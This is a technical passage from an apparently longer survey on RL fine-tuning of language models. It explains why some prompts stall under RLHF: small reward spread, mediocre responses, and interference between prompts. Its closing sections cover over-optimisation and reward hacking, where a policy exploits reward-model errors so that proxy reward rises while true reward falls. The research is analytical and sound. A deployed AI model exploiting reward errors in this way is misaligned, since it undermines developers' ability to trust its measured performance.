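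The closest published method to a separate coefficient for each prompt is a variant of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses the formula for π* to train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) choose β for each pair. They extrapolate from the current and base policies to estimate how clearly the policy would separate the preferred response from the rejected one if β were slightly smaller or larger. If the separation improves steadily as β falls, they use the smaller value for that pair. If it improves steadily as β rises, they use the larger one. Otherwise, they leave β unchanged.

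With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this method achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 46.4% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.3% for ordinary DPO and 43.4% for β-DPO, an earlier method that adjusts β for a whole batch at a time. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, the new method and ordinary DPO both scored 8.0 out of 10. These averages don't show whether previously neglected prompts improved.

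The two adaptive methods also differ in which pairs get a higher β. β-DPO raises it for pairs the policy already separates by a wide margin, while Lee and colleagues found that their method tends to raise it for pairs with a small margin. Both beat ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Raising β in DPO also enlarges a pair's effect on the update, so we can't infer from these results how a separate penalty for each prompt would work under a fixed reward model. Little published work seems to test this directly.

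Rescaling a prompt's rewards has the same effect on the ideal optimum as changing that prompt's β. Methods that equalise the reward spread across prompts, such as quantile calibration, therefore act like a separate β for each prompt. They also have the same weakness. If a prompt's small spread comes entirely from noise in the reward model, equalising it makes the policy move as far in response to noise as it does in response to real improvements on other prompts.

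## Why prompts with little reward spread stall

At the ideal optimum, a prompt with a small reward spread gains little. In practice it may gain even less, because a policy gradient method learns only from differences between the scores of the policy's own responses. If those scores are nearly equal, each training step barely changes the responses. They can then stay close to where they started for a whole run, even when there is a far better response that the reward model would score highly.

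### A prompt with two possible responses

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The policy gives the better one with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. It computes p from a single adjustable number z, called a logit, using the sigmoid function: p = σ(z). If the better response scores Δ points more than the other, the average reward is the lower score plus pΔ. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so the slope of the average reward with respect to z is

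gradient = p(1 − p)Δ

Training moves z at a speed proportional to this gradient. The reward spread on the same prompt is Δ√(p(1 − p)), so the gradient shrinks whenever the spread does. The table compares three invented prompts. The last column assumes that z moves continuously at a speed equal to the gradient, with no KL penalty. Its unit of time is arbitrary.

| Prompt | p | Δ | Reward spread | Gradient | Time until p = 0.9 |
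|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses common, clear gap | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Better response rare | 0.01 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.020 | 61 |
| Scores nearly equal | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 266 |

For the prompt with the rare better response, the reward model separates the two responses clearly, but the policy hardly ever produces the better one. If training draws eight responses per step, 92% of steps will contain only the worse response. All eight scores then equal their average, so the policy gets no signal from that prompt.

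On the prompt with nearly equal scores, the policy produces the better response half the time, but the reward model scores it only slightly higher than the other. A lead of 0.05 points corresponds to winning 51% of comparisons.

Training also proceeds differently on these two prompts. When the better response is rare, the gradient grows as p rises, to 0.18 at p = 0.1 and 0.5 at p = 0.5, so improvement is slow for a long time and then rapid. When the scores are nearly equal, the gradient is already at its maximum at p = 0.5 and can only fall.

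The two prompts also differ at the optimum. With β = 0.2, the optimal policy would give the rare response 99.6% of the time, so a stall on that prompt is a failure of training. On the prompt with nearly equal scores, the optimal share is only 56%, so even perfect training would change little.

### A limit on the gradient of any prompt

A real language model chooses among an enormous number of responses, one token at a time, and millions or billions of parameters affect each choice. Razin and colleagues proved that a small reward spread still implies a small gradient. With rewards scaled to lie between −1 and 1, they showed that

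‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · s^(2/3)

where V(x) is the policy's average reward on prompt x, ‖∇V(x)‖ is the size of its gradient, L is the length of the responses in tokens, and s is the reward spread. The factor γ measures how strongly the model's token scores can react to a small change in the parameters. If the spread falls from 1 to 0.001 and nothing else changes, the limit falls by a factor of 100.

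The proof splits the responses by whether their reward is within c of the average. By Chebyshev's inequality, the responses outside this range have a total probability of at most s²/c², so they contribute little. The responses inside it may be very probable, but if their rewards were exactly equal, the pushes towards some would cancel the pushes towards others. Since their rewards differ from the average by at most c, what remains is at most proportional to c. Choosing c = s^(2/3) makes both bounds proportional to s^(2/3).

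The limit does not depend on the average reward, so a prompt whose responses are all poor can have as small a gradient as one whose responses are all excellent.

A large spread does not guarantee a large gradient, because the limit is only an upper bound. The gradient can also be far below the limit. In the two-response example, making the better response rare cuts the limit to 34% and the gradient to 4% of their former values.

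The same problem affects PPO, even though it maximises a clipped version of the reward objective. Razin and colleagues bounded the difference between the gradients of the two objectives by the distance between the current policy and the policy at the start of the PPO iteration. That distance is zero when each iteration begins and usually remains small.

### Why larger steps do not help

Adam, the usual optimiser for this kind of training, does not make up for the small gradients of individual prompts. It divides each parameter's update by an estimate of the size of that parameter's recent gradients, but only after the contributions of all prompts in the batch have merged into one gradient.

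Suppose a batch contains the three prompts from the table and their gradients point in the same direction. The prompt with the rare better response supplies 4% of the total gradient, and the one with nearly equal scores supplies 2%. Multiplying the total by 10 leaves those shares unchanged and makes the step for the remaining prompt 10 times larger, which may destabilise training. If each prompt had its own parameters, Adam could rescale them separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Changing a prompt's share requires rescaling that prompt's rewards, as some algorithms do by dividing them by their standard deviation.

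A higher learning rate fails for the same reason. Razin and colleagues tested higher rates on NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about passages of text. The average training reward after reinforcement learning was 0.101 at the default rate, and between 0.012 and 0.053 at rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times higher.

They also tried to make the responses more varied by raising the sampling temperature or by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are. The best training rewards were 0.077 and 0.080, again below the default. Such changes can make the gradient larger, but there are so many possible responses that the extra variety is unlikely to lead towards good ones.

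### Evidence from older language models

NarrativeQA is part of GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. Razin and colleagues trained GPT-2 and T5-base, two small models from around 2019, on these datasets with PPO and Adam. They also trained the models to imitate reference answers for comparison. The rewards came from task-specific metrics or learned models such as sentiment classifiers, and none came from a reward model trained on human preferences.

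Three of the seven datasets contained many prompts with a near-zero reward spread and a low average reward. The models had not yet gone through SFT, and when given a passage followed by a question, they often continued the text instead of answering. All these continuations scored badly, so reinforcement learning had little difference in reward to learn from. The same happened on ToTTo, where the task is to describe a table in one sentence.

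If a small reward spread slows improvement, average reward should change the most on the prompts with the largest starting spread. The researchers therefore computed the correlation between each prompt's starting spread and the absolute change in its average reward.

| Dataset | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| ToTTo | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.72 | 0.72 |

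On NarrativeQA and ToTTo, imitation changed rewards about as much on prompts with small spreads as on those with large spreads, while reinforcement learning mostly changed rewards on prompts with large spreads. On IMDB, most prompts with a small spread already had a high average reward. This left both methods little to improve, which explains why the correlation between spread and reward change is the same for both. A correlation of 0.72 under reinforcement learning is therefore not by itself a sign of underfitting.

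Sampling error may account for part of the correlations. With only ten responses per prompt, the measured change tends to be larger where the spread is wide, even if the policy stays the same. Ten responses are also too few to distinguish a prompt with no good responses from one where 1% are good, since a sample of ten would miss the good responses 90% of the time.

A similar pattern appeared across datasets. The researchers took the 10th percentile of the reward spread in each dataset, leaving out prompts with an average reward above 0.9. The lower this percentile was, the worse reinforcement learning did relative to imitation. However, good responses may also have been hardest to find by sampling in the datasets with small spreads, which could have caused the poor results even if the gradient's true size had no effect.

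### A test without sampling error

To tell these explanations apart, Razin and colleagues built tasks with so few possible outputs that they could calculate the exact gradient. They used three classification datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR10 (small photographs) and STS-B (pairs of sentences rated for similarity).

The researchers first trained a network to give several randomly chosen labels for each example. Then they declared one label correct, with a reward of 1, and gave every other label a reward of −1. For some examples, the network had already learned to give the correct label. For others, it had learned to avoid that label, so almost all of its outputs had a reward of −1 and the spread of rewards was tiny.

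Reinforcement learning did well on the examples with a large reward spread, but even with exact gradients it failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time on those with a small spread. Imitation quickly reached the maximum on both kinds. The results were similar with plain gradient descent instead of Adam. In another version, the examples with a small spread began with a fairly high average reward of 0.5, and reinforcement learning still could not maximise the reward on them.

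In the two-response example, if SFT imitates the better response, its gradient on the logit is 1 − p, which is almost 1 when that response is rare. Starting from p = 0.01, reinforcement learning with Δ = 2 takes 54 units of time to reach p = 0.5, and SFT takes 5.6. Starting from p = 0.0001, the times are about 5,000 and 10. Razin and colleagues proved a general version for a simple linear classifier, in which the time needed grows at least as fast as 1/s² for reinforcement learning and no faster than the logarithm of 1/s for SFT.

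The rewards in these tests came from known labels, but the gradient depends only on the scores, so learning should also be slow with a learned reward model when good responses are rare. The tests did not include the other cause of a small spread, because a correct label always scored 2 points more than a wrong one.

### Supervised fine-tuning as a remedy

These results suggest training on example answers first (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), so that good responses become common enough for reinforcement learning to find. On NarrativeQA, this raised the average training reward after reinforcement learning from 0.101 to 0.537. Some of the increase came from imitating the examples, but Razin and colleagues found that the gain during the reinforcement learning stage alone was also roughly 5 to 18 times larger after SFT, depending on how much SFT they did.

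SFT on 1% of the labelled inputs, for 40% of the usual training steps, was enough to bring the final reward on NarrativeQA to 96% of what a full SFT stage achieved. Even a partial stage considerably reduced the number of prompts with a small reward spread. A few examples can apparently teach the model what kind of output a task requires, and reinforcement learning can then improve the answers on many other prompts.

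RLHF now usually follows SFT, so the extreme case, in which a model continues a passage instead of answering a question, is less relevant. The prompts that still stall are more likely to be ones that the SFT data covered poorly.

SFT also can't make up for a reward model that gives responses nearly the same score. In the two-response example, raising p from 0.01 to 0.2 increases the gradient from 0.02 to 0.32 when the gap is 2 points. When the gap is 0.05 points, the gradient can't exceed 0.0125, whatever p is.

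### Learned reward models that separate responses poorly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, a 2025 follow-up, addressed this second cause more directly in experiments with learned reward models. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, after SFT. ArmoRM, a released reward model, simulated the true reward. The researchers used ArmoRM's scores to relabel preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They then trained five reward models, each on a different mix of these pairs and pairs of the policy's own responses.

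The researchers made a sixth reward model by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together while keeping their order. The new model ranked every pair correctly but gave good and bad responses similar scores. With all six models on a common scale, the variance of the scores on a prompt (the square of the reward spread) averaged 0.111 for the new model and between 0.314 and 0.630 for the other five. Those five ranked only 59–66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly.

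With the compressed model, true reward increased significantly more slowly than with less accurate models. Training directly on ArmoRM's scores, which had an average variance of 0.256, was also slower at first than training on one of the imperfect models. The imperfect model's advantage was temporary, as true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell in longer runs with imperfect models.

After one pass through the prompts, average reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward and 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28 with the gain in true reward. An average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation with that gain, at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, and among the five trained ones, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rose together. The compressed model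 provides better evidence because ranking errors can't explain its slow progress.

Best-of-n would not have this difficulty because it uses only the order of the scores. As *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* notes, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for that method. Trying best-of-n on a stalled prompt may therefore help show why it stalled. In the two-response example with nearly equal scores, best-of-8 returns the better response 99.6% of the time, compared with only 8% when the better response is rare.

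Multiplying all scores by a constant to increase their variance did not change the trends in preliminary experiments. When the true gradient is tiny, random variation between sampled responses can dominate its estimate, and multiplying the scores enlarges that noise too. Using the same constant for every prompt also leaves each prompt's share of the total gradient unchanged.

A large variance isn't necessarily useful. In a second set of experiments with four released reward models, RM-Gemma-2B produced the highest variance for every policy tested and the largest gains in proxy reward. But it was inaccurate, so training with it did not lead to higher true reward than training with the other models. The same reward model can also give widely spread rewards to one policy's responses and similar rewards to another's, so developers have to measure the spread on responses from the policy they intend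 to train.

The 2025 results support the claim about individual prompts only indirectly. The main theorem gives a minimum time for the average reward on any chosen prompt to rise by a given amount. This minimum is proportional to the −1/3 power of the reward variance averaged over all training prompts, so it doubles if that average falls to an eighth of its value.

The theorem uses the average variance across prompts, so it does not predict which prompts will be slow. If nine prompts have a variance of 0.01 and a tenth has a variance of 0.9, the average is about 0.1 and the theorem gives the same minimum time for all ten. The correlations also compare whole reward models by their average variance. The per-prompt claim therefore rests mainly on the gradient limit from 2023, which the newer proof uses as a starting point. The proof's new step shows that the gradient can't quickly become large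 again when the average variance is low.

### How mediocre responses hold up learning

A prompt with a large starting reward spread can stall too. Shang and colleagues showed how a common response of middling quality can take over before the policy learns to give the best one.

Suppose a prompt asks for a letter of complaint to a landlord. The policy writes an excellent letter 1% of the time, with a reward of 1, and a serviceable template letter 30% of the time, with a reward of 0.8. The rest of the time it writes one of many different poor letters, each with a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. In a simplified policy where each response has its own independent logit, that logit changes at a speed equal to

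probability of the response × (its reward − the average reward)

This gives 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the excellent letter and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the template. The template's logit rises 26 times faster, even though its reward is lower. Since probabilities must add to 1, the excellent letter becomes less likely at first.

As the template becomes more common, the average reward approaches 0.8 and the excellent letter's advantage shrinks to 0.2. Even if the letter's probability were still 1% when the template reached 99%, the spread would have fallen from 0.84 to 0.02. The gradient would be 0.002, a tenth of its value on the earlier prompt with a rare better response. Measuring the spread before training would not have revealed this drop.

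If the reward model mistakenly gives the template −1, learning speeds up, even though the starting spread is only 0.20. The excellent letter is then the only response with an above-average score, so the policy moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues proved that the delay caused by a mediocre response can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. They assumed a single prompt, exact gradients and a policy in which learning one response does not directly raise or lower the logits of others.

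In simulations where the best, mediocre and worst responses had rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre response and then stagnated, and the delay grew as the best response became rarer. When the mediocre response scored −1 instead, the policy moved directly to the best one. Estimating gradients from samples produced similar trends.

The result depends on how similar the responses are. If the template and the excellent letter share a structure, learning the template may help the policy learn the letter, and the policy may even need the template's middling score to get there. If making one more likely makes the other less likely, the delay grows and the policy may never reach the excellent letter.

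A reward model can also cause a stall by giving a middling score to a poor response. The policy may settle on that response even though the reward model still scores the best response highest. The prompt will then look over-optimised in a comparison before and after training, but more examples of the best response might help.

### Tests with partial credit and 13 reward models

Shang and colleagues tested the effect of mediocre responses on Qwen3-1.7B using rewards that a program could check. They added the same two instructions to every prompt in a dataset, such as starting the response with a verb. One scheme gave a response 0.5 points for each instruction it followed, and the other gave 1 point for following both and nothing otherwise.

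When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only complete success let it learn both. When the two instructions were about equally hard at the start, both schemes tended to work well.

The exceptions included cases where partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, even though one instruction was much easier at the start. An all-or-nothing reward also gives the model almost nothing to learn from if it almost never follows both instructions. The researchers cite earlier work in which training did better when it started with partial credit and switched to the stricter reward later.

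The mechanism could carry over to learned reward models, which usually give middling scores to middling responses. But these models have no obvious equivalent of the all-or-nothing reward, because a learned score has no built-in threshold for complete success. These tests also averaged success rates over prompts with identical instructions, so we can't tell from them how many individual prompts stalled under either scheme.

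The researchers tested a related prediction for learned reward models. If the reward model ranks a worse response above a better one but scores both below the policy's average for that prompt, the mistake should do little harm because training generally doesn't make either response more common. They therefore changed the usual accuracy measure to ignore ranking errors when all the worse responses scored below this average.

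Across four language models and 13 reward models, the modified accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. These results modestly support the idea that an error's effect depends on the policy's other responses. The experiments did not directly test whether mediocre responses stall RLHF, and the theory behind them leaves out the effects of training on other prompts.

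## How training on one prompt can hold back another

Improvement on one prompt can also stall because of the other prompts in the training set. The policy uses the same parameters for all of them, so a training step that improves the answers to one prompt also changes the answers to others, and can make them better or worse.

### The inner product of two gradients

Let V_A and V_B be the policy's average rewards on prompts A and B, and let g_A and g_B be their gradients, the directions in parameter space in which each reward rises fastest. A small step of size η along g_A changes the reward on B by approximately

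change in V_B ≈ η · ⟨g_A, g_B⟩

The brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Training on A also improves B if the inner product is positive, which is called transfer, and makes B worse if it is negative, which is called interference. The formula is accurate to first order, meaning it leaves out terms that become negligible as the step shrinks.

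Real training follows the average gradient of a batch. With N prompts in the batch, prompt B changes by

(η/N) · ( ‖g_B‖² + the sum of ⟨g_i, g_B⟩ over the other prompts i )

The first term, B's own contribution, is never negative and grows with the square of the size of g_B. The influence of the other prompts grows only in proportion to that size. If g_B shrinks to a tenth of its size, B's own contribution falls to a hundredth, but the influence of the others falls only to a tenth. Prompts with small gradients, such as those with little reward spread, therefore depend most on the rest of the batch.

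Suppose a policy has two parameters and trains on two prompts. The easy prompt has gradient (1, 0) and the hard one has gradient (−0.1, 0.2), so their inner product is −0.1. The average gradient is (0.45, 0.1), and a step of size 0.1 moves the parameters by (0.045, 0.01). Reward on the easy prompt rises by 0.045. On the hard prompt, the change in the first parameter lowers reward by 0.0045 and the change in the second raises it by 0.002, so reward falls by 0.0025. Training on the hard prompt alone with the same step size would have raised its reward by 0.005.

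The average reward still rises, by about 0.021, so the training curve looks healthy. Changing only the second parameter would have raised the reward on the hard prompt without lowering it on the easy one. The reward on the hard prompt falls because the easy prompt's gradient is much larger.

### How successful prompts come to dominate

Reinforcement learning tends to widen this gap because the policy learns from its own responses. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the gradient p(1 − p) from the earlier two-response example is 0.21 for a prompt with success rate p = 30% and 0.001 for one with p = 0.1%. The first prompt therefore improves faster, and as its gradient grows, it makes up a larger share of later updates.

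In 2019, Schaul and colleagues named this pattern *ray interference* in work on reinforcement learning with several tasks. Training improves the tasks that already earn reward while the others stall or get worse, and the average reward goes through plateaus.

The first prompt's advantage should fade as p approaches 100%, because its gradient then approaches zero. In the numerical example, the hard prompt starts to gain once the easy prompt's gradient has shrunk from 1 to below 0.5. But if interference has halved the hard prompt's gradient by then, the easy prompt's gradient has to fall below 0.25. A large training set also contains many prompts of medium difficulty, which can dominate one after another.

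### Mixing easy problems with hard ones

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested how adding easy mathematics problems to the training set affects a model's progress on hard ones. They chose 256 hard problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, had failed in all 128 attempts at each. The model solved the easy problems about 30% of the time. A program checked the final answers.

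They report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent responses is correct. For a single prompt with success rate p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so pass@1 is just the success rate. Pass@k for a large k shows whether the policy can solve a problem at all. The table gives pass@1 on the hard problems and on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The guided runs also used the remedy described below.

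| Training problems | Hard, unguided | Hard, guided | AIME, unguided | AIME, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 15.5% | 49.6% | 53.1% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 14.3% | 57.2% | 58.8% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 14.0% | 61.9% | 62.0% |

Without guidance, adding 1,000 easy problems erased most of the progress on the hard problems but raised the AIME score by 12 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at AIME would have considered the change a success.

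Interference may not be the only cause. When two runs have the same number of steps and batch size, a hard problem comes up less often in the run with more easy problems. A smaller experiment with one hard and one easy problem helps to separate the two effects. Qu and colleagues compared two easy problems that the model solved about equally often. Judging by numerical representations of the texts, one was very similar to the hard problem and the other was as dissimilar as possible.

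The model learned the hard problem much more slowly when it also trained on the dissimilar easy problem than when it trained on the hard problem alone. The similar easy problem did less harm, but the paper describes its effect inconsistently, once as a slight speed-up over training on the hard problem alone and once as a large slowdown. Both easy problems took up the same share of training, so dilution can't explain the difference between them. However, the experiment covers very few problems, and similar wording doesn't guarantee similar gradients.

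### Giving the model the start of a solution

*POPE* addresses this by getting more signal from hard problems. For each one, the researchers tried opening passages of several lengths from a human-written solution and kept the shortest from which the model reached the correct answer at least once. If none worked, they used a random passage shorter than a quarter of the solution. The model then trained on each hard problem both without help and with the opening passage and an instruction to continue from it. It never trained to imitate the passage.

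Guidance raised pass@16 on the hard problems from 32.9% to 42.5% when there were no easy problems, and from 25.1% to 36.4% when there were 1,000. The model was scored on the problems without guidance, so what it learned from the guided versions transferred to the unguided ones. The guided version of a problem has a higher success rate and so a larger gradient, which seems to point partly in the same direction as the unguided version's gradient.

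The researchers attribute the transfer to the model's tendency to revisit earlier steps, so that guided responses include reasoning that an unguided response could also reach. When they told the model not to restate any of the opening passage, it did better on the guided versions and worse on the unguided ones, as this explanation predicts.

Guidance also changes the mix of prompts, because it adds a second version of every hard problem. In the run with 1,000 easy problems, this raises the share of hard problems from about 20% to 34%, which may account for some of the improvement.

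Imitating the complete human solutions gave a pass@1 of only 2.0% on the hard problems. Supervised fine-tuning had helped the older models on NarrativeQA, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct already had its own way of reasoning, and Qu and colleagues think imitating a very different style disrupted it.

### When extra weight on hard prompts harms the others

Another possible response is to give hard prompts more weight. Training to maximise pass@k does this automatically, because it multiplies each prompt's gradient by

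k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

For k = 8, this weight is about 7.5 at a success rate of 1% and 0.0001 at 80%. It is never negative, so the gradients of pass@k and pass@1 point in the same direction on any single prompt. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the two objectives can still conflict over a set of prompts.

The simplest example has two prompts that look almost identical to the policy but have opposite correct answers, so their gradients point in nearly opposite directions. The policy succeeds 86% of the time on one and 10% on the other. With k = 10, almost all the weight goes to the second prompt. A single step raises the average pass@10 from 0.83 to 0.95 and lowers the average pass@1 from 0.48 to 0.46.

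To look for such conflicts in real models, Barakat and colleagues computed the inner product of each prompt's gradient with the average pass@1 gradient. To first order, this number is the rate at which ordinary training would change the success rate on that prompt. They tested two open reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems whose answers were checked automatically. One comparison with the larger model used 464 easy problems, with success rates above 85%, and 86 hard ones, with rates below 10%. The inner products were positive for the easy problems and clustered below zero for the hard ones. A small step of ordinary training on this set would therefore tend to lower the success rate on the hard problems.

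The selection of problems favoured this result because it left out every problem of middling difficulty. Easy problems made up 84% of the set, so they largely determined the average gradient. The researchers also measured gradients only in the model's final hidden layer. Estimates for hard problems are noisy because they depend on few correct responses.

Full training without these restrictions supports the theory. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to maximise pass@8 and tested it on 500 new problems. Averaged over five runs, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The cosine of the angle between the two average gradients fell from 0.03 to −0.25. Ordinary RLHF doesn't maximise pass@k, so this isn't evidence that ordinary RLHF lowers the average reward. But it does suggest that any method that gives neglected prompts more weight may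 make the model worse on other prompts.

### Losing solutions that the base policy had

Ordinary training can reduce the range of problems a policy can solve. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) trained three models on about 40,000 mathematics problems with checked answers, using GRPO without a KL penalty. They tested each model on four benchmarks. Pass@1 rose in all 12 model-benchmark combinations, but pass@k for a large k fell below the base model's level in 10 of them. On the Minerva benchmark, for example, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 11.6% to 29.4% on pass@1 but fell from 66.9% to 60.7% on pass@256.

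Training didn't use the benchmark problems, so these losses must have come through the shared parameters. To follow the process step by step, Nguyen and colleagues sampled four base-model responses to each training problem. They then measured how later updates changed the probability of the correct ones. If an update trains on a response y to problem x, the effect on a response y′ to another problem x′ is approximately

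change in log π(y′|x′) ≈ η · ⟨∇log π(y|x), ∇log π(y′|x′)⟩ · A(x, y)

where A is the advantage of y. As training went on, updates increasingly lowered the probability of correct solutions to other problems. When the researchers compared pairs of checkpoints, this measure correlated strongly with the change in pass@128.

The policy can give an old solution a lower probability without losing reward, because it may have found another way to solve the problem. A more telling sign is that the policy improved mostly on problems where the base model already gave correct solutions a high probability, and got worse mostly on problems where the base model gave them a low probability.

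The Qwen models could solve problems either by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. Language was more accurate on the training problems and gradually took over. This preference carried over to other problems, including those in Minerva, where code had been more accurate.

PPO-style clipping did not prevent this, because it acts only on the current batch. The researchers found that changes beyond the clipping range became more common on responses outside the batch. They had more success with a method that trains only on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong and also penalises the policy for forgetting base-model responses. This method beat ordinary GRPO on pass@k for a large k in all 12 combinations, with similar pass@1. Because it makes both changes together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

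### Prompts that fail even without competition

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about why some problems don't improve. They also studied mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They called a problem hard if the model initially solved it less than 10% of the time. They called a hard problem unlearnable if the model still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end of training, despite producing at least one correct response along the way.

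For three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, between 17% and 30% of the hard problems were unlearnable in all three training runs. The models never produced a correct response to many of the others.

Chen and colleagues tested whether incorrect responses cancel what the model learns from correct ones. They compared the gradients of correct and incorrect responses, both within each problem and across the training set, and counted a negative cosine similarity as a sign of interference. They found little interference on the unlearnable problems. On problems the model did learn, the gradients of correct and incorrect responses to the same problem came to oppose each other during training, so such opposition can't explain the failures.

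The training runs are stronger evidence. The researchers trained a model only on the unlearnable problems, with 64 responses to each problem per step, and its reward hardly improved. The training set had no easy problems, so they can't have been holding the model back. Ensuring that every group of eight responses contained one correct answer didn't help either, nor did removing the KL penalty or imitating correct solutions from a larger model.

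Their own explanation is that the model represents these problems badly. Gradients from correct responses to easy problems were very similar to each other, while gradients from unlearnable problems were unlike each other and unlike those from the rest of the training set. When the inner product of two problems' gradients is near zero, training on one neither helps nor harms the other. Even when GPT-5 wrote practice problems meant to require the same strategy as an unlearnable problem, their gradients were often quite different from that problem's. Learning to solve the separate steps of an unlearnable problem also barely improved performance on the full problem.

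GPT-5-mini also rated the reasoning behind correct answers to unlearnable problems as worse. In one case, the model made several errors in calculating a volume but still arrived at the right number. A grader that checks only the final answer rewards such a response, but reinforcing it teaches the model little it could use again.

Further pre-training before reinforcement learning may help. Two models with this extra training had more similar gradients on hard problems than the model they came from, but the comparison didn't test whether they later learned those problems.

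### Do the studies disagree?

The four studies use "interference" to mean different things. Qu and colleagues changed which other problems were in the training set and measured the effect on the hard ones. Barakat and colleagues used gradients to predict the effect of a small training step, while Nguyen and colleagues tracked the probabilities of particular old solutions. Chen and colleagues tested whether correct and incorrect responses work against each other during training. None of their gradient comparisons directly measured whether a gain on one problem caused a loss on another, so their finding of little interference doesn't contradict the other three studies.

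Training on hard problems alone points to different causes. Without easy problems, success on the hard problems in *POPE* rose from under 1% to 13.6%, whereas success on Chen and colleagues' unlearnable problems did not improve. However, the models differed, and Chen and colleagues had deliberately selected problems on which three runs had already failed. Both mechanisms could operate in the same training set. Even without easy problems, the policy in *POPE* failed to solve a hard problem in 16 attempts about two thirds of the time.

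### What might change with a learned reward model

The inner-product formula assumes only that prompts share parameters and that average reward changes smoothly with those parameters. It applies whether a program or a reward model provides the scores, so prompts must affect one another in RLHF too. How often and how much they harm one another is less certain. All four studies used automatically checked answers, so none directly tested this with a learned reward model.

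One reason to expect differences is that a learned reward model rarely gives every response in a group exactly the same score, so a hard prompt nearly always produces some gradient, though this may be mostly noise. Another is that prompts with a large reward spread would dominate, and these aren't always the ones the policy answers best.

A checked reward can't rise above 1, so a dominant prompt eventually can't improve any further and its gradient fades. A learned score has no natural ceiling, so if the policy keeps finding ways to raise the score on a prompt, including by exploiting the reward model's errors, that prompt could keep dominating the updates for much longer.

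Transfer between prompts may also be more common. If a reward model scores longer answers higher on most prompts, the gradients from those prompts will partly align, and proxy reward can rise on all of them whether or not the answers improve. The KL penalty, which Qu and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues left out, might limit the harm to performance on a prompt by keeping the policy closer to its original responses.

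Researchers could test this directly by training one policy on prompts with a small reward spread and another on the same prompts mixed with prompts that have a large spread. Both policies would need the same number of responses and updates for the shared prompts, so that dilution couldn't explain the result. A separate evaluator could then measure the gain in true reward on each shared prompt.

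## Why other prompts are over-optimised at the same time

Training can already be making answers to some prompts worse while progress on others stalls. How soon this happens for each prompt depends on where the reward model's errors lie. Errors among low-scoring responses do little harm, but overrating some of the highest-scoring responses does more harm as optimisation gets stronger.

### Two prompts under best-of-n

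Best-of-n makes the effect easy to calculate because n is its only setting. A response's proxy-reward quantile, u, is the share of base-policy responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If there are no ties, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for base responses, so the best of n responses has an average u of n/(n + 1) and an average u¹⁰ of n/(n + 10).

Suppose that true reward is u on prompt A and u − 0.5u¹⁰ on prompt B. The reward model ranks A's responses perfectly. On B, the subtracted term is negligible for most responses but reaches 0.5 at u = 1, so true reward rises until u = 0.84 and then falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The highest-scoring answers to B might turn everything into a list or tell the user to consult a professional. The average true reward is n/(n + 1) on A and n/(n + 1) − 0.5n/(n + 10) on B.

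| n | Prompt A | Prompt B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

B peaks near n = 6, while A keeps improving. Stopping at 6 leaves A well short of what it could reach, and going on to 100 loses more than half of B's gain. Both choices give the same average of 0.76, so a developer can't tell from the average which of the two problems the system has. The best single n is about 15, where B is already past its peak and A can still improve. With n = 6 for B and n = 100 for A, the average would be 0.83.

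Best-of-n has the same KL divergence from the base policy on both prompts at every n, so B's decline doesn't come from moving further from that policy. The decline is also hard to predict from the reward model's ordinary accuracy, since the model correctly ranks about 93% of random pairs of base responses to B.

### The turning point

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derived a general condition for the peak. If t(u) is the true reward at quantile u, and n can take any positive value, the peak is at the n for which

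∫ t(u) · (1 + n log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1

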